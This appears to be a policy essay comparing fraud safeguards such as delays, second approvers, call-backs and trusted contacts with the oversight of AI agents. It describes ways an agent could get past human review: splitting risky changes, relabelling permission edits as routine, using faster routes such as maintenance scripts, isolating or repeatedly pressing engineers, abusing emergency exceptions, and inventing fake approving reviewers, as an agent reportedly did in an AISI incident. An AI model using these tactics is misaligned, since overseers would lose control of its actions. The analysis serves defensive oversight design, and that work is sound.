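A fraudster can coach a target to wait out a mandatory delay, and Japan's Financial Services Agency seems to expect something like this. In August 2026 it asked all of the country's cryptocurrency exchanges to block withdrawals for a period after a customer deposits money or buys cryptocurrency. Its *Request for Further Strengthening of Measures to Prevent Fraud Using Crypto-Assets* (2026) also singles out customers who withdraw large sums, or withdraw often, soon after the block ends.

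Coaching works less well if somebody uses the wait to investigate. The Asia Business Daily's *JT Chin-ae Savings Bank Female Employee Prevents Billion-Won Voice Phishing Scam* describes a customer who firmly denied being deceived and rejected every suggestion from the bank's staff. When a manager surnamed Kim asked where he was taking the cash, he said he was going by taxi to a neighbourhood that didn't match his registered address, so she kept him talking. Meanwhile, the branch manager rang his mobile, found it engaged, and then saw a suspicious number on a phone lying on a chair in the lobby. They called the police, who confirmed that the caller was a fraudster. The conversation left the customer as convinced as before, so the delay helped only because the two managers used it to investigate.

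An AI agent might be better than a fraudster at waiting. A gang loses money while a victim sits in a motel, but an agent can file a request on Monday that it will not need until Wednesday and carry on with other work. The delay achieves nothing unless someone looks at the request in the meantime.

Persuaders can also split a large request into small ones. India's proposed threshold applied to each transfer, so a fraudster who wanted ₹100,000 could have asked for eleven payments of about ₹9,100. The simplest remedy is to apply the threshold to the total of the payments. The new Indian draft moves toward this with limits per recipient and per day, as Mithun MK reports in *RBI draft*. But customers set those limits themselves, so a fraudster could try to persuade them to choose higher ones.

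Splitting is a bigger problem for AI oversight, because a software change has no obvious measure of size like an amount in rupees. One line in a permissions file can matter more than a thousand lines elsewhere, and ten edits that look harmless can add up to a dangerous change. A company would do better to delay certain kinds of action, such as any change to permissions or backups, than to choose what to delay by size or by the agent's own estimate of the risk.

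The third way to avoid a delay is to use a faster route, as Korean fraudsters appear to have done when Bithumb dropped its safeguard. In Singapore, scammers got victims to buy gold bars and hand them over in at least 131 cases in 2025. The police said gold was harder to trace, but nobody has shown that bank restrictions caused the switch to gold.

A delay is still useful when it displaces crime, because the alternatives are usually worse for the criminal. A gang that wants gold needs the victim to visit a shop and an accomplice to collect the bars, and the accomplice can be arrested. The suicide findings of Edwards and colleagues also suggest that people don't always find a substitute. But a company has to apply the delay to every route to the same result. If an agent must wait a day to change the live database through the approval system but can do it at once with a maintenance script, the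 delay will mainly teach it to use the script.

### Honest users and real emergencies

Most delayed payments are honest, and a delay may cause a family to miss the deadline for a house deposit or leave a small firm unable to pay its staff on time. In Korea, people who unknowingly received stolen money have had their accounts suspended for long periods. The regulator now wants banks to give people who object a decision within five business days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?*.

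Inconvenience to users can lead companies to abandon a safeguard. Three Korean exchanges dropped a delay that appears to have worked, because users found it a nuisance, and each exchange probably feared losing customers to faster rivals. The Korean regulator responded by supporting standard terms for all exchanges. An AI company would be similarly tempted to drop delays if its competitors let their agents work without pauses.

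British law requires a bank that delays a payment to tell the customer about the hold, and makes the bank liable for any resulting charges or interest, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). This discourages careless holds, though it may also make banks reluctant to use justified ones.

Real emergencies call for an exception, and Korea's exemption for bank counters is a more promising model than India's whitelisting. Both let urgent payments through, but a customer at the counter has to deal with someone who can ask questions. This safeguard is only partial, since American tellers often had doubts and paid out anyway. Similarly, an engineer with a real outage should be able to reach a colleague who can approve an exception within minutes, rather than press a button that skips the wait.

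A company can reduce the need for exceptions by delaying only actions that are hard to undo. The Indian draft would give customers a "Stop Switch" that blocks all outgoing payments with one tap. Turning payments back on would require proof of identity at least as strong as turning them off, and banks could add a waiting period. Similarly, a company could pause an agent or restore yesterday's version of the payment system immediately, but wait a day before giving the agent new powers. An agent that claims fixing the outage can't wait would have to explain why a temporary rollback wouldn't be enough.

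### Which features of a delay appear to matter

The strongest case is for making delays automatic. The handgun laws and the Korean cryptocurrency delay applied without anyone having to suspect a particular person, and they are the only delays discussed here with notable measured effects. Singapore's restriction orders may be very effective against individual scams, but 12 orders can do little in a country with 37,308 reported cases in a year.

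There is less direct evidence that the target should be unable to waive the delay. No study has compared the same hold with and without a waiver, so the argument rests on cases such as the Korean man whose bank waived the delay when he phoned. Such cases seem reason enough not to let the engineer who is dealing with the agent waive it.

Of the three features, contact with another person during the wait has been measured least well, even though the British government and the Indian central bank both based proposals on it. Handgun buyers evidently benefit from waiting even without such contact, but they don't face a persuader who could also use the extra time.

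None of the evidence establishes how long a delay should be. Korea's 30-minute delay suits a bank that has to freeze an account, and a delay of four business days suits one that has to reach a customer who isn't answering the phone. For an agent's request, a sensible starting point is the time a colleague needs to examine the change without the agent's help. A two-hour delay that works well in the afternoon is too short if it begins at midnight, when nobody is available to look.

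## Field evidence on second approvers and outside contacts

A waiting period helps an engineer most when somebody else uses the time to look at the agent's request. Organisations arrange this either by requiring a second person to agree before an action goes ahead, or by giving the decision-maker someone to consult, who may not hear about the problem in time.

### Two-person rules in banks and missile bases

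Banks have long split risky jobs between two people. Two employees may each know half of the combination to a vault. When a bank sends a large payment, one employee (the "maker") enters the details and another (the "checker") releases the money. Splitting jobs this way mainly guards against theft, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

A second approver gives less protection against a mistake that everyone shares. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. According to the New York court that heard the dispute, all three believed that filling in one field on the screen would keep the rest of the money inside the bank, but the software required them to fill in three fields. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved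 it too.

The American armed forces apply a stricter rule to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers check the codes in a launch order and then turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach at the same time.

These steps check whether an order is genuine but not whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force forced him out. Much like the launch officers, two engineers who each confirm only that a request came from the company's own agent and has a valid ticket number have not checked whether the change is a good idea.

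A two-person rule also depends on people knowing when it applies. In August 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing the missiles carried dummies. Several people had skipped inspections, and the officer who checked the aircraft looked only at the side with the unarmed missiles. The Air Force's special rules for nuclear weapons had no effect while nobody knew the warheads were on board. An agent could avoid a second approver by labelling a permissions change as routine maintenance, so the approval system has to classify a change by what it does.

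A second person can help even without any extra information. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near B-59, a Soviet submarine that was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In that account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it. Other veterans dispute this account. If it is true, Arkhipov knew no more than the captain, but he was calmer and had the standing to object. That is a reason to choose a second approver who has not spent the day dealing with the same emergency.

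### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. An early comparison, which *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* calls a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications when two nurses checked each drug and 2.98 when one did. That is about one fewer error per 1,160 medications, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered much in practice.

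*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. The review therefore found too little good evidence to tell whether double-checking works, though some later work, including *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites it as showing that double-checking is ineffective.

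The most informative study is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021). Observers in an Australian children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Another researcher, who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked, compared the observed doses with the children's medical records.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses nearly always did one. But in 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse gave the second nurse information that could influence the result, such as what the dose should be. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check. The mandatory checks had no detectable effect on errors or their severity.

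Suppose the first nurse to check doses misses 100 wrong ones in a year. A second nurse who works out every dose independently and catches 90% of errors would miss ten. If the second nurse instead accepts the first nurse's figure nine times out of ten, and works out the rest with the same accuracy, 91 errors would remain. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases, with two signatures beside every dose.

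Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the hospital made checking optional. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for the other optional doses. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. But the checks were not randomly assigned, so the nurses who asked for them may instead have been more careful.

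Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 independent checks, too few to measure how well independent checking works. Their result is evidence against primed checking, which is what a company gets if its second reviewer starts by reading the agent's explanation. The equivalent of calculating the dose alone would be for the reviewer to read the fault report, write down which permissions the repair should need, and only then open the agent's request.

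Urgency makes checking worse. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes emergency drills in which nurses could have corrected 29 errors when they double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the mistake.

Staff may also skip most of a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise in a mock hospital room with planted hazards, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary as common barriers. All of these could arise in a software team, especially the last if the agent's previous 200 requests were fine.

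A second checker may even make the first one less careful, since each can leave the responsibility to the other. Surveys are a poor way to test this. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found no significant difference in frequent errors between units that double-checked the preparation of every drug and units that checked none. Units that checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that checked every drug, but they may have treated sicker babies or been more honest about their mistakes.

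Nurses check for accidents, which don't adapt to the person checking. Weak checks would therefore probably do even worse against a persuader.

### Pathé and the shared secret

On 8 March 2018, Dertje Meijer, who ran the Dutch branch of the French cinema group Pathé, received an email that appeared to come from the group's chief executive. It asked whether the accountancy firm KPMG had contacted her. Meijer spoke to her finance director, Edwin Slutter, and replied that KPMG had not. The next message said that Pathé was buying a company in Dubai and needed the Dutch branch to pay €826,521, which it would get back later that month. *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (DutchNews, 2018) quotes the sender's demand for secrecy from the court documents: "I and I alone will notify the affected parties in due time."

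Meijer had doubts from the start and told Slutter the emails were strange when she forwarded them to him. She asked the sender whether the payment could go ahead without the supervisory board, and later asked to discuss it by phone. The fraudsters answered that they would deal with the board and that a phone call would breach KPMG's standards, according to von Sychowski's *Details of Pathé Nederland’s €19.2M Loss to “CEO-fraud” Revealed* (2018). Slutter wrote back to Meijer that he had never experienced a process like it, but he and Meijer went on paying.

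Two senior people, one of them a former KPMG accountant, had seen the requests, and both had noticed something odd. But everything they knew about the takeover came from the same sender. Because the takeover was secret, they could discuss their doubts only with each other, and neither had anything new to tell the other. Each may also have been reassured that the other was willing to go along.

The fraud came to light because the Dutch branch ran short of money and drew on the parent company's cash pool to make the later payments. Headquarters in Paris asked what the withdrawals were for, and a phone conversation then exposed the fraud at once. By then the branch had sent €19,244,304, more than four-fifths of it after the first two payments.

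People in Paris could recognize the fraud without being cleverer or more suspicious than Meijer, because they knew there was no takeover. If the parent company had asked its question before releasing the first withdrawal, it could have prevented most of the loss. Two engineers whom an agent has sworn to secrecy over a supposed security flaw are in the same position as Meijer and Slutter. Letting a third engineer in on the secret would not help much, because the third approver needs to be someone who would know if there were no flaw.

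### Arup and the fake meeting

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering company, got a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, according to SC Media, but stopped worrying after he joined a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. A police superintendent explains in Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* that everyone the employee saw was fake.

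Over the next week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain, Prakash reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024).

Police said the fraudsters had made the fakes from video and audio on YouTube (HKFP, 2024). The meeting was prerecorded, so the fake participants could not have answered questions. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, says that the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. The Standard reports that the supposed finance chief left in a hurry. A police inspector told the newspaper that such fraudsters pretend to be very busy so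 that employees don't ask for clarification, and that subordinates seldom interrupt a boss anyway. In this case, the urgency protected the false corroboration by leaving no time for questions that would have exposed it.

Two real people were involved at Pathé, but both relied on a single source. The Arup employee was the only real person involved in his case, though he thought he had several sources. He rightly suspected the first message and would have been safer if he had skipped the meeting. As in Asch's experiments, a few agreeing voices were enough to override what a person could see for himself.

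An AI agent could produce the same effect by filling a chat thread with fake colleagues who approve, much as the agent in the AISI incident invented reviewers. Counting approvals is useless unless the company knows who gave them. Each approver could sign with a physical security key that the agent cannot use. This would have stopped the fake colleagues at Arup from approving anything, but it would not have helped at Pathé, where both approvers were real.

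### Calling back on a known number

Hong Kong's police advise people to confirm any request for money with a phone call, and for years the FBI has told American companies to call back on a number they already have. At both Pathé and Arup, the first real conversation with head office ended the fraud.

When an employee checks a request by phone, it matters who places the call. Von Sychowski also mentions a healthcare company that lost £18.5 million to a man who telephoned a financial controller in its Scottish office and posed as a senior colleague. They spoke several times, but the controller was always talking to the fraudster. In a call-back, the employee finds the number in the company's own records and dials it, ideally on a phone free of malicious apps that could hijack the call.

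A question that only the real person can answer may work as well. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a confidential acquisition. According to Bloomberg, the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This test is less useful against an AI agent that can read the company's email, where the book's title might appear.

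The police also suggest asking a person on a video call to turn their head, which can distort a fake. Such tricks will stop working as the fakes get better. With a call-back, the employee doesn't need to spot anything wrong with the face or voice.

No trial seems to have measured how much call-backs reduce fraud. The cases show that the check works when somebody does it, but that people rarely do it under pressure. In May 2024, three months after the police had publicised the Arup case, an employee of another company in Hong Kong sent nearly HK$4 million to fraudsters after a video meeting with a fake finance chief. A company could make its payment system hold the money until someone in another office has recorded the result of a call-back.

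### Trusted contacts at American brokers

American brokers must try to arrange an outside contact for customers before there is any trouble. Rule 4512 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises them, requires a firm to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a "trusted contact" for each individual's account. The contact has no power over the account, but the firm can call this person if it cannot reach the customer or suspects that someone is exploiting the customer.

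Rule 2165 adds time by letting a firm hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or a younger adult who cannot protect their own interests. The hold can last up to 25 business days, or 55 if the firm has reported the case to the authorities. The firm normally has to tell the trusted contact about the hold.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* reports that 42% of investors surveyed in 2024 said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Of those who had not, 81% could not remember a firm asking them to, and 49% said they would be willing. If all the willing investors did so, the share with a trusted contact would rise to about two-thirds. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, notes that some firms did not explain in writing when they might call the contact, which probably discouraged some investors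 from naming one.

FINRA does not estimate how much money the contacts have saved. Uptake limits how many customers they can help. If 42% of customers have a contact, the firm suspects half of the frauds, and it reaches the contact in time in half of those cases, only about one fraud in ten leads to a timely call, and the contact must then persuade the customer.

Outside authorities are often slow to help. Some firms told FINRA that the agencies they had reported cases to had not answered requests for an update. Partly for this reason, FINRA has proposed allowing holds of up to 145 business days. An engineer whose payment system has stopped could not wait nearly that long for the security team, so a company that sets up a consultation channel also has to staff it.

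FINRA also wants a new Rule 2166, which would let firms briefly delay transactions for customers of any age if they suspect fraud. It first suggested a limit of five business days, but raised it to ten in the version it sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August (FINRA, 2026). The SEC took comments until 30 September, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*.

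FINRA's first draft required firms to notify the trusted contact within two business days. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted the notice to be optional when a firm suspects fraud but has not identified the client as vulnerable. This has some merit, since a healthy 40-year-old may not want a parent to hear about every odd transaction. But the customer chose the contact for this sort of occasion. If the notice is optional, a customer coached by a fraudster can ask the firm not to give it, and many firms would rather not upset a client.

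The draft rule makes an exception if the firm reasonably believes the contact is involved in the fraud, as relatives and carers sometimes are. An AI agent should therefore have no say in whom an engineer consults, and the engineer should not pick someone who depends on the same agent for information.

### Training bank and shop staff

Another approach is to train the tellers and cashiers who serve fraud victims. In 2019, researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated BankSafe, an AARP course that teaches bank staff to recognise and report financial exploitation. Over six months, trained staff saved customers about 16 times as much money as untrained staff.

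This is encouraging, but the ratio may exaggerate the benefit. A few large cases can dominate a dollar total. Trained staff may also have become better at recording what they prevented.

Britain's Banking Protocol, which began in 2016, lets branch staff call the police when a customer seems to have been tricked into withdrawing money for a fraudster. The trade association UK Finance credited it with stopping about £45 million of fraud in 2020. Neither this figure nor the 51% figure for Americans who kept their money after an intervention is compared with results for similar customers when nobody intervened.

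Comparable trials with shop staff are hard to find, even though the Social Security callers sent many of their victims to buy gift cards. A cashier has less time with each customer than a teller does and usually can't see the customer's past transactions.

A company that uses AI agents probably needs to train more people than the engineers who approve requests. Much like the cashier, a help desk worker who resets a password or a colleague asked for a quick second check sees a small part of a story that somebody else has prepared.

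### Trusted contacts in ChatGPT

In May 2026 OpenAI adopted the idea for ChatGPT, offering adults a feature that alerts a person they have chosen if the user appears to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must first accept an invitation. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that software scans for worrying conversations, and ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the conversation, which the company aims to do in under an hour. The alert gives only the general reason for concern and includes none of the chat.

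Unlike most help features, this one doesn't require the user to ask for help at the worst moment, because it acts automatically on a decision the user made when they were doing better. In cases like those in the lawsuits against OpenAI, it could get a relative or friend involved again.

The feature is voluntary, and the people who need it most may have nobody to name. Users can also remove their contact at any time, even after months of conversations that have turned them against that person. OpenAI gave no figures for uptake or results when it announced the feature.

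It also does nothing for overseers. It covers self-harm, not fraud or manipulation, and OpenAI does not enable it in the shared workspaces it sells to businesses and universities. A workplace version would presumably monitor for other behavior, such as an agent discouraging an engineer from asking a colleague. The monitoring software would have to be independent of the agent, because otherwise the agent could fail to report itself.

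### Why people leave a channel unused

Meijer and the Arup employee could have phoned colleagues able to correct them, but secrecy kept them from calling. A demand for secrecy sounds suspicious in a family, but the fraudsters made it seem professional. Companies often keep takeovers quiet for good reasons, and a senior manager who gossips about one can lose their job. Staff are also right to discuss security flaws with as few people as possible. A company can deal with the need for secrecy by naming someone staff may always consult, however confidential the matter.

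Each payment makes a fraud more shameful to discover. After the first €826,521, a call to Paris could have revealed that Meijer and Slutter had already given that money away, so they had a reason not to want to know. Nothing in the court's findings shows that they thought this way, but it would be a very human reaction. An engineer who has approved nine of an agent's requests faces a similar difficulty with the tenth, because asking about it may reveal that the other nine approvals were mistakes.

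Fear of punishment makes this worse. Pathé dismissed both executives, although outside investigators found no evidence that either had been involved in the fraud. According to the Dutch trade magazine Security Management, the judge in Slutter's case thought the charge that he had ignored warning signs went too far and annulled his immediate dismissal. Slutter still lost his job that December. Pathé may have had good grounds for losing confidence in the two executives, but employees elsewhere who read about the case could conclude that they should keep quiet about a terrible mistake.

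Persuaders can still influence people who are in contact with outsiders by coaching them or making them distrust those outsiders. The Social Security callers told victims how to answer cashiers' questions, and Korean fraudsters turned customers against their banks before the banks called. Both methods require the persuader to guess who will step in and what they will ask. An AI agent that has read the security team's past decisions could guess both fairly well.

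Some people don't use a channel because they feel no doubt. After the video meeting, the Arup employee thought he had already checked. Telling staff to consult somebody whenever they feel unsure doesn't help people who feel sure, and they are the most likely to approve something harmful.

### Contact that the target does not have to start

Outsiders can also make contact first. In a field experiment published by Susanne Scheibe and colleagues in 2014, volunteers phoned past victims of telemarketing fraud to warn them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher who had worked as a telemarketer called them with a made-up offer. People who had been warned were less likely to accept the offer, even if the warning was about a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but its effect faded between the second and fourth weeks.

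The people in this experiment didn't have to feel doubt or look up a number. Scheibe and colleagues also had a comparison group that received no relevant warning, which figures from banks and police usually lack. However, the mock caller made only one pitch and had no chance to turn anyone against the volunteers, which a real fraudster might do. The warning's effect faded, which suggests that a single training session about AI manipulation would not protect an engineer for long.

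Australian authorities have used payment records to find people sending money to countries with many romance and investment frauds, and have written to warn them. Officials reported that well over half of the people who got a letter stopped sending money, at least for a time. Some would have stopped anyway because they had run out of money or become suspicious, and others may have found a different way to send it. Still, the letters reached people who had not asked for help and might never have asked.

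The outside check at Pathé was also automatic, because the Paris office asked its question without waiting for Meijer or Slutter to consult it. A company could deliberately set up such a check by having any change to an agent's permissions trigger a message to someone on another team, who must reply before the change takes effect. The EU's AI Act similarly requires two people to confirm a match from some biometric systems.

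A message that doesn't need a reply is easier on everyone, but it may achieve little. A colleague who receives 60 notifications a day, nearly all harmless, will soon stop reading them. Requiring a reply takes much more of the reviewer's time. Westbrook and colleagues timed the nurses' double-checks at an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, an agent that made 100 requests a day would take more than ten hours of a second reviewer's time, and the reviewer would have good reason to skim the agent's explanation and sign. Independent review is therefore realistic only for a small number of requests.

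## Models of the safeguards and their use in AI oversight

A company that can afford only a few independent reviews needs some idea of how much protection each safeguard gives. Three small models can help. All their numbers are invented, so they illustrate how the safeguards behave but do not predict how often an agent would mislead an engineer.

### Waiting for an outside check

Suppose that outside checks reach the engineer at random moments, at an average rate of r an hour. A check might be a reply from the security team, or a colleague mentioning that the payment system looks fine. The chance that no check arrives within T hours is exp(−rT), so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − exp(−rT).

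With r = 0.1, or one check every ten hours on average, the chance of a check before a one-hour deadline is 9.5%. A 24-hour delay raises this to 90.9%. But if the agent has reduced r to 0.005 (one check every 200 hours) by isolating the engineer, the chance of a check within 24 hours is only 11.3%.

The chance of a check depends only on the product of r and T. An isolated engineer who waits 20 hours has the same chance as a well-connected one who decides within the hour. A company that imposes a delay without protecting the engineer's contact with other people may therefore gain very little.

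The formula also assumes that the agent does nothing during the wait. Suppose instead that the agent keeps arguing, and that the engineer becomes convinced at an average rate of s per hour, after which a check would make no difference. The check then has to arrive before the engineer is convinced, and the chance that it does so within T hours is r/(r + s) × (1 − exp(−(r + s)T)). The table uses s = 0.05 for an agent that keeps arguing.

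| Chance of a check in time to help | 1 hour | 24 hours | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected engineer, silent agent | 9.5% | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| Isolated engineer, silent agent | 0.5% | 11.3% | 81.4% |
| Connected engineer, agent keeps arguing | 9.3% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| Isolated engineer, agent keeps arguing | 0.5% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

When the agent keeps arguing, a longer wait soon stops helping. The chance can never exceed r/(r + s), which is 9.1% for the isolated engineer. Closing the conversation about a request once the agent has submitted it would restore the figures for a silent agent, and the agent could continue its other work.

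Real checks do not happen at random times, and few happen in the middle of the night. A company can also guarantee a check by assigning a colleague to examine the request before the delay ends. The protection then depends on whether the colleague knows anything that the engineer doesn't.

### Three reviewers with the same reading matter

Suppose three reviewers must all approve a request, and the agent has a 30% chance of persuading each of them. If their verdicts are independent, it has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of persuading all three.

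Now suppose that one time in five the three reviewers in effect share a single verdict because they have read the same material, such as the agent's own summary. The agent then has a 30% chance of persuading all three, the same as its chance of persuading one. The overall figure becomes 0.8 × 2.7% + 0.2 × 30%, or 8.2%, which is three times the figure for reviewers who are always independent.

Six of the 8.2 percentage points come from the shared verdicts, and adding reviewers does not reduce those six. A fourth reviewer would lower the total only to 6.6%. Keeping three reviewers but giving them different sources, so that they share a verdict only one time in ten, would lower it to 5.4%.

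An agent may also ask more than once. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 24% if the reviewers judge independently and 57% if their verdicts are partly shared. Repeated attempts are normal for these systems. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies a request. This is useful when the obstacle is a missing file, but much less so when a reviewer has considered the request and refused it.

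Ten attempts on the same reviewers wouldn't be fully independent. A reviewer who spots a fault the first time will probably spot it again, but might also give in out of weariness. A company can avoid depending on how reviewers respond to repeated requests by treating a refused request and its later variants as one case, which stays refused until somebody brings new facts from a source other than the agent.

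### When persuaded people persuade their colleagues

Some people worried about highly persuasive AI have proposed stricter arrangements for newly trained models. In one published proposal, only a few designated employees would talk to such a model. They would work in pairs with different backgrounds, and one member would approve the model's answers before the other saw them. They would exchange less than one message with the model every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour. They would have no power to change the company's code or access permissions.

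The limit on contact has some experimental support, since an AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers restricted it to human speed and length. The separation of duties could be a much stronger safeguard. If the employee who talks to the model can't approve anything, persuading that employee achieves nothing by itself, because the employee would still have to win over a colleague who has access.

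The proposal assumes that a person persuaded by the AI will not persuade others in turn, because they lack the AI's ability to do so. Some evidence supports this, since much of the AI's advantage in the debating experiments came from producing more claims than anyone could repeat from memory. But a colleague has earned trust over years, and the human debaters in those experiments still shifted opinions about two-thirds as far as the AI did. At Pathé's Dutch branch, the finance director went along with the payments even though Meijer had told him of her doubts.

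In the reviewer model, the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the first reviewer has a 0.3 chance of being persuaded and, if persuaded, speaks up for the request, which doubles each colleague's chance to 0.6. All three then approve 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 10.8% of the time, four times the rate for independent reviewers. Separated duties reduce the success rate of harmful requests to zero only if the assumption holds completely. If the agent persuades its contact 30% of the time and the contact then persuades the colleague with access 30% of the time, harmful requests succeed 9% of the time.

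When every reviewer must approve a request, one who would refuse can block it without convincing the others. Discussion before the vote gives reviewers who are already persuaded a chance to win over the one who would have refused. Discussion can also let reviewers correct each other, but this helps mainly when each holds a piece of evidence that looks harmless alone. Having reviewers record their verdicts before they talk keeps that benefit, as long as a refusal can be withdrawn only for a stated reason.

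*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a similar precaution against the agent itself, in which people write down their own view before they see its recommendation.

A limit of one message every four minutes would be impractical for an engineer using an agent to repair a payment system, but it makes more sense for the first tests of a powerful new model. A company could still separate duties in everyday work by having the engineer work with the agent while someone who never talks to it controls the permissions file.

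### Emergency exceptions

For the third model, suppose that the normal route needs approval from three independent reviewers, and the agent persuades all three 2.7% of the time, while an emergency exception lets one engineer approve alone. If the agent can get any case classed as urgent, its chance of success rises to 30%, and the other two reviewers add no protection. The exception can also weaken a delay. If it cuts a 24-hour wait to one hour, the chance of an outside check falls from 90.9% to 9.5%.

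A partial weakness also helps the agent. If it can get half of its cases classed as urgent, its overall chance of success is 16.4%, six times the normal figure.

The riskiest design lets the same engineer decide both whether there is an emergency and whether to approve the agent's request. An engineer who believes the agent's account of the outage will probably declare an emergency and approve the request.

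Suppose instead that someone outside the conversation has to grant the exception. This person checks instruments the agent cannot write to, and wrongly agrees one time in 20. The agent then succeeds 4.1% of the time, counting both the exception and the normal route. One well-informed person who is available at short notice recovers nearly all the protection that a loose exception would lose.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring AI companies to test each new model for a minimum period before using it internally for anything else, with an exception of roughly this kind. In an emergency, an outside auditor could release one named version early, but only to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage that a newly patched version could counter. A standards or legislative body would then confirm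 or revoke the decision.

Under this design, the developer cannot grant itself the exception, and each permission covers only one version in one incident. The later review would also give the authorities a record of how many emergencies were real.

Many emergencies need no exception, because a reversible holding action, such as restoring the previous version of the payment system, can limit the damage while the normal review goes ahead. Whoever grants exceptions then has fewer cases and can look at each one properly.

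Holding an action for review can also cause problems. In *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk, Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix criticise the instinct to freeze all changes when something breaks. During a blanket freeze, bugs stay unfixed and security patches wait. When the freeze ends, the backlog reaches the live system all at once. Presumably it would also reach the reviewers all at once, making hasty approvals more likely. A company should therefore hold the disputed change and let unrelated ones continue.

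### The European Union's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires multi-person review for one kind of AI, remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

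The rule does not apply yet. The Act's requirements for this group of high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The word "separately" seems to rule out a second signature added after a glance at the first. But the article doesn't require the two people to use different evidence. If both compare the same blurred camera image with the same database photograph, which the system picked because the faces look alike, they may well make the same mistake. In the model, two reviewers are both wrong 9% of the time if their verdicts are independent, and 13.2% of the time if they share a verdict one time in five. Finding out where the identified person was that day would probably help more than a third look at the picture.

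The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. This is a large gap because a wrong identification can do great harm in these areas. However, legislators decide on the exemption in advance, so nobody can create it by convincing an officer on duty that a particular case is urgent. This makes it harder to exploit than an exception the officer could invoke.

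Article 14(5) targets mistaken identifications, not persuasion, and does not cover an agent that asks an engineer for database access. The Act's general oversight requirements are broader. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise them, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to interpret, override and reverse what a system does, and to watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision.

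### Waiting periods for new AI models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out ideas for AI legislation and voluntary steps by the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In one of these steps, an experiment, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei also suggests a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

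The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Amodei does not present it as a defence against persuasion, but it does put time between a new model's arrival and one of its most consequential uses. In the delay model, a 14-day wait gives even an isolated overseer an 81.4% chance of an outside check if the AI is silent, but only a 9.1% chance if it keeps arguing. The commitment, quoted in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), restricts only one kind of research, so staff can still talk to the new model about other things.

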